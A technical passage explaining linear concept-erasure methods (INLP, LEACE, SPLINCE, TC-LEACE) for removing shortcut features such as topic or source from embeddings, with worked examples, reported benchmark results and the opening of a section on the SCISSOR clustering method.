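Because the loss is convex, a linear predictor's average loss within a group is at least the loss at its average score for that group. If all groups have the same mean embedding, the predictor gives them all the same average score, so a constant guess equal to that score does at least as well. Equal means are therefore enough. If the means differ, giving a small weight to the direction of the difference lowers the cross-entropy. The third condition follows because a coordinate's covariance with membership in a group equals the group's share of the data times the difference between the coordinate's mean in that group and its overall mean.

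The guarantee limits loss but not accuracy. Suppose that after erasure one coordinate is 0 for every furniture review, while for food reviews it is 1 in 90% of cases and −9 in the rest. Both groups have a mean of 0, but if they are equal in size, a threshold at 0.5 classifies 95% of the reviews correctly by topic. A probe trained on topic with cross-entropy wouldn't learn that threshold, since its best weight is zero, but a head trained on sentiment could still learn one close to it.

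The theorem also shows that an eraser needs to remove at most k − 1 dimensions for k groups, because the differences between group means span no more than that. Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech categories from BERT's embeddings by removing 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, and a linear classifier could still predict the categories more accurately than by always guessing the most common one.

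### The LEACE formula

Many matrices satisfy Ad = 0. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, chooses the one that changes the embeddings least. It minimises the distortion, which is the average squared distance between an embedding and its erased version. The solution is

r(x) = x − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(+1/2) (x − μ).

Here μ is the mean embedding and Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings. Σ^(+1/2) is the pseudo-inverse of the square root of Σ, which works like an ordinary inverse but ignores directions in which the embeddings don't vary. Reading from right to left, the formula does the following:

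1. It subtracts the mean.
2. It multiplies by Σ^(+1/2). This is called whitening, and it gives every direction a variance of 1 and makes the coordinates uncorrelated.
3. It applies P, the orthogonal projection onto the directions in which the whitened embeddings covary with the shortcut.
4. It multiplies by Σ^(1/2) to undo the whitening, then subtracts the result from the original embedding.

For a shortcut with two values, the formula simplifies to

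r(x) = x − [w·(x − μ) / w·d] d, where w = Σ⁺d.

Up to scale, w is the weight vector of the least-squares linear predictor of the shortcut. LEACE uses this predictor to estimate how much of the shortcut an embedding contains, then moves the embedding along d until the prediction equals the average prediction. The mean-difference projection also moves embeddings along d, but it uses d as the predictor, which ignores correlations between coordinates. If INLP's probe is fitted by least squares, INLP moves embeddings along w instead of d. This generally leaves the group means different, so INLP needs more rounds.

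### A worked example

Suppose an embedding has two coordinates, e₁ and e₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.5. The shortcut covaries only with e₂, so d points along the second axis.

An orthogonal projection sets the second coordinate to zero, giving (e₁, 0). The distortion is the variance of e₂, which is 1.0.

For LEACE, w is proportional to (−0.5, 1). The formula therefore subtracts e₂ − 0.5e₁ from the second coordinate, leaving (e₁, 0.5e₁). The distortion is

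E[(e₂ − 0.5e₁)²] = 1 − 2(0.5)(0.5) + 0.25 = 0.75.

The second coordinate is now a multiple of e₁, which has no covariance with the shortcut, so the erasure is complete. LEACE keeps the part of e₂ that can be predicted from e₁, which the orthogonal projection throws away.

| Method | Result | Distortion | Shortcut erased? |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | (0.8e₁ + 0.4e₂, 0.4e₁ + 0.2e₂) | 0.60 | No |
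| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 2.00 | Yes |
| Orthogonal projection along d | (e₁, 0) | 1.00 | Yes |
| LEACE | (e₁, 0.5e₁) | 0.75 | Yes |

The first probe in INLP gives e₁ a negative weight because subtracting e₁ cancels the part of e₂ unrelated to the shortcut. Projecting out that probe's weight vector mixes the shortcut into both coordinates. The second round then removes the one remaining dimension, so e₁ is lost even though it never covaried with the shortcut. Embeddings with hundreds of dimensions can go through many rounds before no dimensions are left, but they lose useful features in the same way.

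### When lower distortion matters

If the user retrains the head, the choice between LEACE and the orthogonal projection may make no difference. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proves that erasers which remove the same directions give identical predictions after the user refits an unregularised linear head. In the example, (e₁, 0) and (e₁, 0.5e₁) both contain only e₁, so a head can get the same score from either. Lower distortion can help if the user keeps the old head, penalises large weights or compares embeddings by distance.

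Refitting the head can also undo some of the benefit. Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to BERT embeddings of the biographies. Accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gender gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the head on the erased embeddings, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158. This is probably because LEACE equalises the means for women and men overall, not within each profession, so the new head could still use gender differences among nurses or professors. INLP had a gap of 0.095 after refitting, but it used 300 probes fitted within professions and lowered accuracy by more than five points.

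### SPLINCE: preserving the task signal

LEACE limits the total change to the embedding, regardless of which changes matter for the task. Holstege and colleagues address this with SPLINCE, which removes all covariance with the shortcut and leaves the covariance with the task label unchanged. Among the linear maps that do both, SPLINCE uses the one that distorts the embedding least.

Suppose the task label in the worked example has a covariance of 0.4 with each coordinate. LEACE turns the second coordinate into 0.5e₁, which halves its covariance with the label to 0.2. SPLINCE returns (e₁, e₁), which keeps both covariances at 0.4 but has a distortion of 1.0. An unregularised head makes the same predictions from either version. But if squared weights are penalised, a score of s·e₁ incurs a penalty of s² after the orthogonal projection, 0.8s² after LEACE and 0.5s² after SPLINCE. A penalised head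 can therefore use the remaining task signal with a smaller penalty after SPLINCE.

This can go badly wrong when the task and the shortcut covary with nearly the same direction. If the label's covariance is 0.05 with e₁ and 0.4 with e₂, the only linear map that removes the shortcut's covariance and keeps the label's gives (e₁, 8e₁), with a distortion of 57. It preserves the covariance of 0.4 by multiplying a weak signal by eight, which also multiplies the noise. If the two directions are exactly the same, no linear map can meet both conditions.

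Holstege and colleagues report that SPLINCE outperformed other erasers on benchmarks including the biographies and WinoBias, a test of gender stereotypes in how models resolve pronouns. More recently, in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) try to separate the task from the shortcut before erasing anything. They measure how much the two overlap by fitting a probe for the task before and after LEACE removes the shortcut. If the probe's loss is 0.30 below that of a constant guess before erasure and 0.24 below it afterwards, the overlap is 1 − 0.24/0.30 = 0.2. They train a transformation of the embeddings to reduce this overlap, then apply an existing eraser. Across their datasets and erasers, worst-group accuracy rose by an average of 21.89 points, while about the same amount of shortcut information remained.

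### When the shortcut label is available at prediction time

LEACE has to estimate the shortcut from the embedding. If a system also receives the true shortcut label z for each new input, it can make a smaller edit. Belrose and colleagues derive the best one:

r(x, z) = x − Σxz Σzz⁺ (z − E[z]).

Σxz is the covariance between embeddings and shortcut labels, and Σzz is the covariance of the labels. For categorical labels such as language, the formula subtracts the mean embedding of the input's group and adds the overall mean. With a German document, it subtracts the mean embedding of German documents and adds the mean over all languages.

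Suppose z in the worked example has variance 1 and covariance 0.6 with e₂. The formula then returns (e₁, e₂ − 0.6z), which has a distortion of 0.36 instead of 0.75. The method suits archives that record the source of every document, but it can't handle a document from a source that was missing when the user computed the means.

### The data each method needs

| Method | Needed to fit it | Needed for a new input | Dimensions removed for a two-valued shortcut |
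|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Shortcut labels, plus task labels if the probes are fitted within classes | Embedding | One per round |
| Projection along the mean difference | Shortcut labels | Embedding | One |
| LEACE | Shortcut labels | Embedding | One |
| SPLINCE | Shortcut labels and task labels | Embedding | One |
| LEACE with known shortcut labels | Shortcut labels | Embedding and shortcut label | None |
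| Group-balanced head | Both labels on the same few hundred examples | Embedding | None |

All the erasers also need task labels later, to train the head.

The mean-difference projection needs fewer examples than LEACE because it estimates only two averages, not a full covariance matrix. For embeddings of 3,072 numbers, that matrix has about 4.7 million distinct entries. With 1,000 reviews, the least-squares predictor inside LEACE can fit the topic labels perfectly, so the training embeddings look fully erased even though the predictor's estimates for new reviews are unreliable. The check in step 4 therefore has to use held-out examples.

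One compromise is to blend the estimated covariance matrix with the identity matrix. The formula for a two-valued shortcut still gives Ad = 0 when any positive-definite matrix replaces Σ⁺, so the blend keeps the group means equal on the fitting data and loses only the guarantee of minimum distortion. Using the identity matrix alone gives the mean-difference projection. Belrose and colleagues used a related blend of LEACE and an orthogonal projection when LEACE made some vectors inside a language model grow out of control.

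### Removing source and language from document embeddings

*The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Sachan and colleagues, 2025) tested LEACE on a task that depends directly on distances between embeddings. Embeddings of documents pooled from several sources often group by source or language instead of content. One likely cause is that each training batch often comes from a single source, so training includes few examples of matching texts across sources.

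The study covered ten text encoders and two kinds of task. In the first, the researchers pooled newspaper articles, summaries of US congressional bills and executive orders, all labelled with the same 21 policy categories. They erased the source from the embeddings and used k-means to group the documents into 21 clusters. They measured purity, the share of documents that belong to the most common category in their cluster.

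In the second task, each document had a counterpart about the same event from another source or in another language. The data included summaries of US Supreme Court cases from three websites, Swiss court summaries in three languages and news articles in several languages. The researchers kept up to 1,024 pairs in each setting and added unpaired documents as distractors. Recall@1 is the share of paired documents whose nearest neighbour is the right counterpart. The researchers fitted the eraser using only source or language labels, not the policy categories or the pairings.

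| Documents | Label erased | Encoder | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and newspapers | Source | GIST-small | Purity | 0.380 | 0.549 |
| Executive orders and newspapers | Source | E5-small | Purity | 0.289 | 0.290 |
| LexisNexis and Wikipedia case summaries | Source | E5-base | Recall@1 | 0.188 | 0.341 |
| Oyez and Wikipedia case summaries | Source | E5-base | Recall@1 | 0.371 | 0.737 |
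| German and Italian court summaries | Language | E5-large | Recall@1 | 0.175 | 0.826 |
| German and Italian court summaries | Language | MiniLM | Recall@1 | 0.003 | 0.023 |
| French and Italian court summaries | Language | E5-base | Recall@1 | 0.821 | 0.979 |
| English and non-English news | Language | E5-base | Recall@1 | 0.466 | 0.601 |

Purity rose for all ten encoders in every combination of sources, though sometimes by almost nothing. The largest gains came from multilingual encoders on pairs of distant languages. E5-large evidently represented the content of German and Italian documents similarly, but before erasure the distances between embeddings mostly reflected language. Purity stayed close to zero for MiniLM, an English encoder, because its embeddings had little shared content for the eraser to uncover.

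The gains were larger when the embeddings varied mostly along one direction. Across the paired datasets, the share of variance along the main direction had a correlation of 0.79 with the percentage improvement in Recall@1. In the German and French court summaries, that direction separated the two languages almost perfectly. This suggests removing the main direction, which needs no labels. When Fan and colleagues tried this on the Supreme Court summaries, it occasionally beat LEACE but sometimes did worse than leaving the embeddings unchanged. It also sharply reduced scores on other retrieval benchmarks.

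LEACE had almost no effect on those other benchmarks. The researchers tested two erasers, one fitted to bills and newspapers and the other to LexisNexis and Wikipedia, on legal and news retrieval tasks, using each eraser with two encoders. No retrieval score fell by more than 0.009, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the largest rise was 0.021. Sentence similarity results also barely changed. This is unsurprising because each eraser removes only one of several hundred dimensions. A task that depends on the difference between sources could still suffer.

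In a further test on 28 tasks that involve finding translations, erasing language from a stronger encoder changed more than half of the scores by less than 0.01. No score fell by more than 0.01, and the largest rise was from 0.283 to 0.500.

The method didn't help when there were many small groups. Erasing the source didn't improve retrieval for the English news articles, which came from dozens of sources, many with only a handful of articles. Fan and colleagues suggest merging similar sources first, for example into local and national newspapers. They also cite a 2024 study by Zhiqi Huang and colleagues in which erasing language gave mixed results on standard multilingual retrieval. One possible reason is that those tasks match short queries to documents, not documents to each other.

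Fan and colleagues measured clustering and retrieval but did not test whether erasure improved the out-of-distribution accuracy of a trained head. Their Swiss data were also well suited to erasure. Every court decision had a summary in all three languages, and they chose at random which versions to discard, so language was almost independent of content. In the shop's training data, by contrast, topic predicts sentiment for 90% of the reviews.

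## How projection fails when the shortcut predicts the label

Because the shop's food reviews are mostly positive and its furniture reviews mostly negative, the difference between their average embeddings is partly a difference in sentiment. An eraser that removes this difference also removes some of the sentiment signal. If the shortcut and label are strongly linked, the repaired head can do much worse on its worst group than the plain head.

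### A worked example

Suppose the label y and the shortcut s are each +1 or −1, equally often, and agree in 90% of the training examples. The embedding is (y, s) plus independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each coordinate. In the shop example, the first coordinate would be a noisy measure of sentiment and the second a noisy measure of topic.

Take a head with weights (a, b) and no offset. Its score averages a + b on positive aligned examples and a − b on positive conflicting ones. The noise in the score has a standard deviation of 0.5√(a² + b²), and negative examples mirror the positive ones. The accuracies are therefore

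aligned: Φ((a + b) / (0.5√(a² + b²)))

conflicting: Φ((a − b) / (0.5√(a² + b²)))

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. A head that ignores the shortcut has weights (1, 0) and gets Φ(2) = 97.7% of every group right.

The plain head, fitted by least squares, has weights Σ⁻¹c, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the embedding and c holds each coordinate's covariance with the label. The average of y·s is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so c = (1, 0.8). Each coordinate has a variance of 1.25, and the covariance between them is 0.8. The weights are therefore proportional to (0.61, 0.20), and the head classifies 99.4% of aligned examples and 89.9% of conflicting examples correctly. The linear head with the highest possible training accuracy relies slightly less on the shortcut and scores about 99% on aligned examples and 93% on conflicting ones.

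LEACE maps the embedding's covariance with the shortcut, (0.8, 1), to zero. A head on the erased embeddings can then use only the perpendicular direction, (1, −0.8). Its accuracy is Φ(0.2/0.64) = 62.3% on aligned examples and Φ(1.8/0.64) = 99.8% on conflicting ones. The head still depends on the shortcut, but with the opposite sign, so the topic "food" lowers its score for a positive review.

| Repair | Weights of the refitted head | Aligned | Conflicting |
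|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain head) | (0.61, 0.20) | 99.4% | 89.9% |
| INLP, one round | (0.61, −0.20) | 89.9% | 99.4% |
| LEACE fitted to the training data | (1, −0.8) | 62.3% | 99.8% |
| LEACE fitted to balanced data, or within each label | (1, 0) | 97.7% | 97.7% |

Other erasers with the same target don't help. The mean-difference projection and SPLINCE remove the same direction as LEACE, so by a theorem of Holstege and colleagues, a refitted, unregularised head makes the same predictions after any of the three. The formula for known shortcut labels subtracts each group's mean, (0.8s, s). This leaves y − 0.8s plus noise in the first coordinate and only noise in the second, so accuracy on aligned examples is Φ(0.2/0.5) = 65.5%.

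The last row of the table shows that the fault lies in the data used to fit the eraser. In balanced data, y and s are unrelated, so the covariance with the shortcut is (0, 1) and LEACE removes only the topic coordinate. The same happens within one label. Among positive reviews, the sentiment coordinate doesn't vary with topic, while s has a variance of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so the covariance is (0, 0.36). The direction that LEACE removes from the skewed data is the sum of two parts:

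(0.8, 1) = (0, 0.36) + (0.8, 0.64).

The part (0, 0.36) is the difference between topics among reviews with the same label. The part (0.8, 0.64), which contains the sentiment, exists only because the label and the topic are correlated.

Projection does more damage the more strongly the shortcut predicts the label. In this example, LEACE does worse than the plain head once the label and shortcut agree more than half the time.

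| Agreement in training | Worst group, plain head | Worst group, after LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 60% | 97.2% | 94.2% |
| 70% | 96.5% | 86.7% |
| 80% | 94.9% | 75.4% |
| 90% | 89.9% | 62.3% |
| 95% | 80.8% | 55.9% |

LEACE fitted to skewed data can still help if the core feature is much noisier than the shortcut. Suppose topic and sentiment agree in 90% of examples, the sentiment coordinate has noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the topic coordinate has no noise. The plain least-squares head then gets 11% of conflicting examples right, and LEACE raises worst-group accuracy to 58%. Fitting LEACE to balanced data would raise it to 84%.

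### Why a probe for the shortcut uses task features

In the worked example, a probe for the shortcut gives weight to sentiment because sentiment helps it predict the shortcut despite the noise. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this can happen even when the shortcut's own features predict it perfectly. Their proof covers max-margin classifiers, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training points. Unpenalized logistic regression approaches this boundary on separable data if trained long enough.

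Four reviews are enough to show the effect:

| Review | Sentiment coordinate | Topic coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, food | 1 | 1 |
| Negative, food | −1 | 3 |
| Negative, furniture | −1 | −1 |
| Positive, furniture | 1 | −3 |

A probe that uses only the topic coordinate gets all four topics right, and its nearest points are 1 away from the boundary. Weighting the topic and sentiment coordinates equally doesn't improve accuracy, but it increases that distance to 1.41, so max-margin training produces equal weights.

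The general argument starts with a clean probe, which uses only shortcut features. Turning its weights by a small angle θ towards the task features has two effects on the points nearest the boundary: the shortcut features' contribution shrinks by a fraction of about θ²/2, and the task features add an amount proportional to θ. When θ is small, the gain exceeds the loss. Points further away can move slightly closer to the boundary without becoming the nearest.

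The proof assumes that task features and shortcut features occupy separate coordinates, that the shortcut features perfectly separate the shortcut's values, and that the task features also separate those values among the points nearest the clean probe's boundary. The first two assumptions favour the probe, so Kumar and colleagues argue that real embeddings will be harder for it. The third assumption captures the correlation between label and shortcut.

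Their Theorem 3.2 applies this to INLP, which repeatedly projects out the probe's weight vector. If the probe uses both task and shortcut features, the first projection mixes them, and later projections can't undo the mixing. In the four-review example, the projection sends the positive food review and the negative furniture review to the same point, (0, 0), so no head can tell them apart. If the probe used only task features, the projection would damage them and leave the shortcut intact.

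According to the theorem, INLP can also reduce every embedding to zero after enough rounds. Each projection shortens the embeddings as long as the new probe uses a direction in which they still vary. In the four-review example, every embedding reaches zero after two rounds.

Kumar and colleagues then tested INLP without these assumptions. They built classifiers that didn't use the shortcut by training on examples with only one shortcut value, such as sentences without negation. They froze the encoder and the head, and applied INLP using data in which label and shortcut agreed to varying degrees. Removing only the shortcut would have left these classifiers' accuracy unchanged.

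| Task | Shortcut | Accuracy after many rounds, if label and shortcut were correlated |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI: does one sentence contradict another? | Negation words | About 50% (chance) |
| Twitter: does a tweet mention another user? | Author's gender | Below 60% |
| Twitter: is a tweet positive or negative? | Author's race, estimated from dialect and location | Below 60% |
| Synthetic: does a text contain number words? | Length of the text | About 50% (chance) |

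On the synthetic texts, accuracy fell to chance at every level of agreement, and fell sooner when agreement was higher. Stopping early didn't solve the problem. At 80% agreement, the classifier's accuracy began to drop after about seven rounds. By then, adding or removing a text's padding changed the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before INLP began. Retraining the head after every round gave similar results.

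The theory predicts that the embeddings shrink to zero. On the real datasets they shrank less than that, probably because they contained features unrelated to the shortcut. The real-data tests were also unusually harsh, because the encoder, a language model called RoBERTa, had been trained on examples with only one shortcut value. On balanced data, a probe could predict the shortcut only at chance, so INLP had little to remove except task features. A general-purpose encoder usually represents the shortcut, so the task signal in its embeddings may last longer. The synthetic test avoids this problem because its embeddings, which were sums of pretrained word vectors, contained both the shortcut and the task feature.

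Kumar and colleagues found a related problem with adversarial removal, which trains a representation so that the head succeeds and a probe for the shortcut fails. Under their assumptions, when a linear map is trained this way on a frozen embedding, a map that keeps some of the shortcut gives the head a wider margin than a clean map does. The probe is equally accurate on both, so its accuracy can't show which one training has produced. In their experiments, where they also trained the encoder, adversarial removal reduced but did not eliminate reliance on negation in MultiNLI, and made no significant difference on the two Twitter tasks.

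LEACE avoids this gradual destruction, but the one dimension it removes can still contain the task signal, as the worked example shows.

### Why global and within-label erasure conflict

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this problem affects every eraser that aims at linear guardedness over the whole dataset. If the label and the shortcut are associated, an embedding can't be linearly guarded both over the whole dataset and within each label unless it has lost its linear task signal.

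The proof takes a few lines. Let β be the share of positive reviews among food reviews minus the share among furniture reviews, which is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in the shop. Suppose a linear score averages g₁ for positive reviews and g₀ for negative ones, whatever their topic. Its average over all food reviews is then 0.9g₁ + 0.1g₀, and over all furniture reviews 0.1g₁ + 0.9g₀. The difference is

β(g₁ − g₀).

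Global guardedness requires the two topics to have equal average scores, so this difference must be zero. Since β isn't zero, g₁ must equal g₀, and the score no longer separates positive from negative reviews on average. A score that does separate them can satisfy global guardedness only if food and furniture reviews with the same label get different average scores.

The head that LEACE leaves in the worked example does that. Its average score is 0.2 for positive food reviews and −1.8 for negative ones, so the average over all food reviews is 0.9(0.2) + 0.1(−1.8) = 0. For furniture, the averages are 1.8 for positive reviews and −0.2 for negative ones, and the overall average is again 0. A topic probe detects no topic signal, but positive food reviews score 1.6 lower on average than positive furniture reviews.

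Neither keeping more of the task signal, as SPLINCE does, nor using a stronger eraser removes the conflict. He and colleagues also proved a nonlinear version. If an embedding is statistically independent of the shortcut but still carries information about a label associated with the shortcut, it must contain information about the shortcut among examples with the same label.

### Erasing within each label

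He and colleagues therefore propose Task-Conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), which removes only the shortcut differences among examples with the same label. It computes the covariance between embedding and shortcut separately for each label, which gives the shop one vector for positive reviews and one for negative reviews. It then applies the LEACE formula, with Σ still computed from the whole dataset and P projecting onto the span of the two whitened vectors. When the label and shortcut each take two values, this removes at most two dimensions. Fitting requires the task label and shortcut label for every example, but the finished map applies to new embeddings without either. In the worked example, both covariance vectors point along the topic coordinate, so TC-LEACE removes one dimension and leaves a head that scores 97.7% in every group. A probe would still predict topic from the repaired embeddings,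 because sentiment predicts topic in the training data.

The method is meant to protect privacy, for example when a hospital wants to share image embeddings for one diagnosis without revealing other facts about its patients. He and colleagues studied chest radiographs from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand, with pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) as the task and the presence of a chest tube as the private attribute. Doctors treat pneumothorax with chest tubes, so 88% of the images with a tube showed the condition, compared with 11% of those without. Chest tubes are also a known shortcut for pneumothorax classifiers, so the results are relevant to shortcut removal.

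The table reports AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. The encoder was RAD-DINO, trained on chest radiographs. "Treated" means the image shows a tube.

| Measurement | Unmodified | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head, pneumothorax in all images | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Linear head, treated pneumothorax against images with neither | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |
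| Linear head, untreated pneumothorax against images with neither | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| Small neural network, pneumothorax in all images | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Linear probe, tube among images with the same diagnosis | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Best probe, tube among images with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE's harm was greatest for treated pneumothorax, the aligned group, as in the worked example. TC-LEACE avoided 76% of the overall loss for the linear head and hid the tube about as well as LEACE did. But both erasers made untreated pneumothorax harder to detect than in the unmodified embeddings, and a classifier that relies on tubes is most dangerous for untreated patients. One reason may be that only about 100 training images showed a tube without pneumothorax, too few to estimate a direction reliably among 768 dimensions.

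In the same study, subtracting the average embedding for each value of a known attribute made the tube easier to detect among patients with the same diagnosis than in the unmodified embeddings. A neural network's AUROC for detecting it rose by 0.066 to 0.142 across three encoders. This is the failure expected from the worked example for the formula with known shortcut labels.

He and colleagues then tested 85 pairs of attributes from CelebA with four general image encoders. Most pairs were weakly associated, and LEACE reduced the linear head's performance only slightly. The clearest effect was on comparisons between faces that differ in the private attribute. Among the most strongly associated third of pairs, where β averaged 0.23, these comparisons accounted for a loss of 0.031 to 0.039 in AUROC, and TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of that loss. Among the most weakly associated third,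 TC-LEACE was very slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it can remove two dimensions instead of one. Over all 85 pairs, TC-LEACE's improvement over LEACE wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

For robustness, the most useful part of this work is its choice of target. If every linear score has the same average for aligned and conflicting examples with the same label, a difference in average score can't make a linear head more accurate on one group. The spread of scores can still differ between the groups, so accuracy can too. The privacy results matter less, because a classifier can be robust even when its embedding reveals the shortcut, as long as its predictions don't depend on the shortcut. All the test images came from the same sources as the training images, with the same link between task and attribute, so the study doesn't measure out-of-distribution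 accuracy.

### When the encoder represents both features in similar directions

In the worked example, sentiment and topic had perpendicular directions in the embedding and were correlated only in the training data. An encoder can also represent two features in overlapping directions, and balancing the data doesn't remove that overlap.

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, work out what the overlap costs. Let u and v be vectors of length 1 for the task and the shortcut, with cosine similarity ρ. Removing the shortcut direction by orthogonal projection leaves the task vector with a squared length of

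1 − ρ².

At a cosine of 0.8, 36% of the squared length remains, so the vector shrinks to 0.6 of its original length.

Another linear map can remove v and keep u exactly, but it must amplify something else. To see why, write u = ρv + √(1 − ρ²)·q, where q is a vector of length 1 perpendicular to v. The map sends v to zero and u to itself, so it has to send q to u/√(1 − ρ²). Any such map therefore stretches some direction by at least

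1 / √(1 − ρ²),

which is 1.67 at a cosine of 0.8. If the cosine is 1 or −1, no linear map can remove one feature and keep the other.

Preserving the length of the task vector doesn't help a refitted head. Suppose the label adds +u or −u to the embedding, the shortcut adds +v or −v, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction. Let u have length 1, with a component of length 0.6 perpendicular to v. Orthogonal projection leaves a task signal of 0.6 and noise of 0.5, while the map that preserves u gives a signal of 1 and noise of 0.83. The signal-to-noise ratio is 1.2 in both cases, so a head classifies Φ(1.2) = 88.5% of each group correctly, compared with 97.7% if u and v were perpendicular. No linear head on the original embedding does better on its worst group, so the limit comes from the encoder and would already appear in a group-balanced head's score.

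Samanta and colleagues showed the extreme case in small autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. They gave two features, A and B, exactly opposite directions, then used LEACE to erase information about whether B was present. In 30 networks, the AUROC for detecting B fell from 0.853 to 0.502, but the average squared error in reconstructing A rose from 0.020 to 0.044.

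Such overlap can also arise in ordinary training. When the encoder learned its own directions, features A and B ended up nearly opposite in 13 of 240 runs if they occurred independently, and in 116 of 240 if they never occurred together. Preventing co-occurrence also made each feature rarer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of co-occurrence. Nobody has shown how common nearly opposite pairs are in large pretrained encoders.

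### What nonlinear predictors still recover

Shortcut groups with equal average embeddings can still differ in other ways. Suppose a coordinate is 0 for every furniture review, +1 for half of the food reviews and −1 for the other half. Both groups average 0, but the topic can still be recovered from the coordinate's square, which is 0 for furniture and 1 for food.

On CelebA, embeddings could still predict the shortcut attribute after LEACE. A linear probe had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser, as the theory requires. On new faces, linear probes reached 0.538 to 0.554 across encoders, while a small neural network reached 0.863 to 0.903. Among faces with the same task label, 92% to 97% of the advantage over chance in predicting the attribute remained, depending on the encoder.

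Samanta and colleagues found a similar gap in their autoencoders after a different intervention. They retrained the encoder to reconstruct every feature except B, which greatly weakened B's contribution to the compressed vector. A linear probe then detected B at near chance, with an AUROC of 0.508, but a model built from decision trees reached 0.718. Adding noise equal to 10% of the vector's original typical size removed most of this remaining signal, lowering the tree model's AUROC to 0.506.

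These leftovers matter mainly when the eraser is followed by a small neural network rather than a linear head. On the chest radiographs, LEACE lowered the linear head's AUROC by 0.176 but a neural network's by only 0.021, so the network recovered most of the hidden task signal. When the network is trained on the same skewed data, recovering the shortcut also lowers its training loss.

Nonlinear erasers are meant to close this gap. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) lets the user choose how many dimensions a projection keeps, and keeping fewer makes the concept steadily harder to recover. *MANCE* (Avitan, 2026) edits the embeddings in small steps guided by a classifier for the concept. Each step stays close to the region where natural embeddings lie, which is meant to protect correlated information. The best version applies a closed-form eraser first. But He and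 colleagues' nonlinear result implies that an eraser can't make the embedding fully independent of a shortcut associated with the label without distorting the label signal. On a skewed training set, a stronger eraser with a global target may do more harm than a weaker one.

### Warning signs and remedies

Before fitting an eraser, a user can estimate the damage by computing β from the label counts. He et al. show that, in a simple model with equal spreads, global erasure multiplies the separation between aligned positive and negative examples by 1 − β and the separation between conflicting ones by 1 + β. With β = 0.8, the factors are 0.2 and 1.8, which match the average scores in the worked example. The model's predictions were off by about 0.003 in AUROC on the CelebA pairs. For the chest radiographs, the model predicted a loss of 0.146 on comparisons between images with and without a tube,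 and the actual loss was 0.128.

After erasure, accuracy on aligned examples may fall sharply while accuracy on conflicting ones rises. This means that the eraser has reversed the head's reliance on the shortcut. A test set made up mainly of conflicting examples would hide the problem. So can the spuriousness score that Kumar and colleagues propose, which is

|1 − (accuracy on conflicting examples) / (accuracy of a clean head on conflicting examples)|.

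In the worked example, worst-group accuracy fell from 89.9% with the plain head to 62.3% after LEACE, yet the score dropped from 0.08 to 0.02, which looks like an improvement. Reporting all four groups is safer.

Two further checks look at the eraser directly:

- Train a head on examples with a single shortcut value, such as food reviews only, so that it has no reason to use the shortcut. Apply the eraser without retraining the head. Kumar and colleagues recommend this as a sanity check, because a good eraser should hardly change such a head's predictions. In the worked example, a head with weights (1, 0) would drop from 97.7% to 62.3% on aligned examples.
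- Train probes for the shortcut separately among positive and negative examples. A probe on the whole dataset can be at chance while these probes succeed. He and colleagues recommend including nonlinear probes and reporting each label's result.

If these checks fail and the user has conflicting examples with both labels, the simplest remedy is to refit the eraser on balanced data. The shop could count each conflicting review nine times when it computes the means and covariances. TC-LEACE is better if the shortcut looks different in positive and negative reviews, because one averaged direction would miss part of it. INLP used an early version of this idea when it fitted probes within a single profession. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) instead estimates the task and shortcut directions together, so that a probe for one doesn't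 also pick up the other. Holstege and colleagues point out that earlier methods which remove a different subspace to protect the task all give up global linear guardedness, which is acceptable for a user who wants robustness rather than secrecy.

These remedies need the same labels as a group-balanced head, which is simpler to fit and also scores 97.7% in every group of the worked example. They also make the eraser specific to one task, so the shop would need a separate eraser for each label associated with topic and would lose much of the appeal of repairing the embedding once for many heads.

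None of the remedies works if the label and shortcut agree in every training example. LEACE leaves only the direction (1, −1). Aligned examples average zero along that direction, so the head classifies them at chance. TC-LEACE removes nothing because the shortcut doesn't vary within a label, and reweighting can't help because there are no conflicting examples.

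## Small trained modules that break up label-skewed clusters

Erasers require a label for the shortcut, which many datasets don't have. The user can instead group similar embeddings and train a small module between the frozen encoder and the head to break up the label-skewed clusters. SCISSOR, by Yang and colleagues, is the most direct example of this approach.

### How SCISSOR works

1. Compute the cosine similarity between every pair of training embeddings, and rescale the results into the probabilities of a random walk from one example to another. Markov clustering then alternates two operations. Squaring the matrix gives the probabilities after twice as many steps. Raising each entry to a power and rescaling strengthens the likely moves and weakens the rest. Eventually the matrix splits into separate blocks, and each block is a cluster.
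2. Sort the clusters by label balance and train on the skewed ones. Yang and colleagues kept the balanced ones for testing.
3. Take each training example as an anchor and draw three others at random: a positive example (same label, different cluster), an intermediate example (same label, same cluster) and a negative example (different label).
4. Combine these four into triplets and train the module on them.
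5. Cluster the module's outputs and repeat, because examples that leave one skewed cluster may form another.
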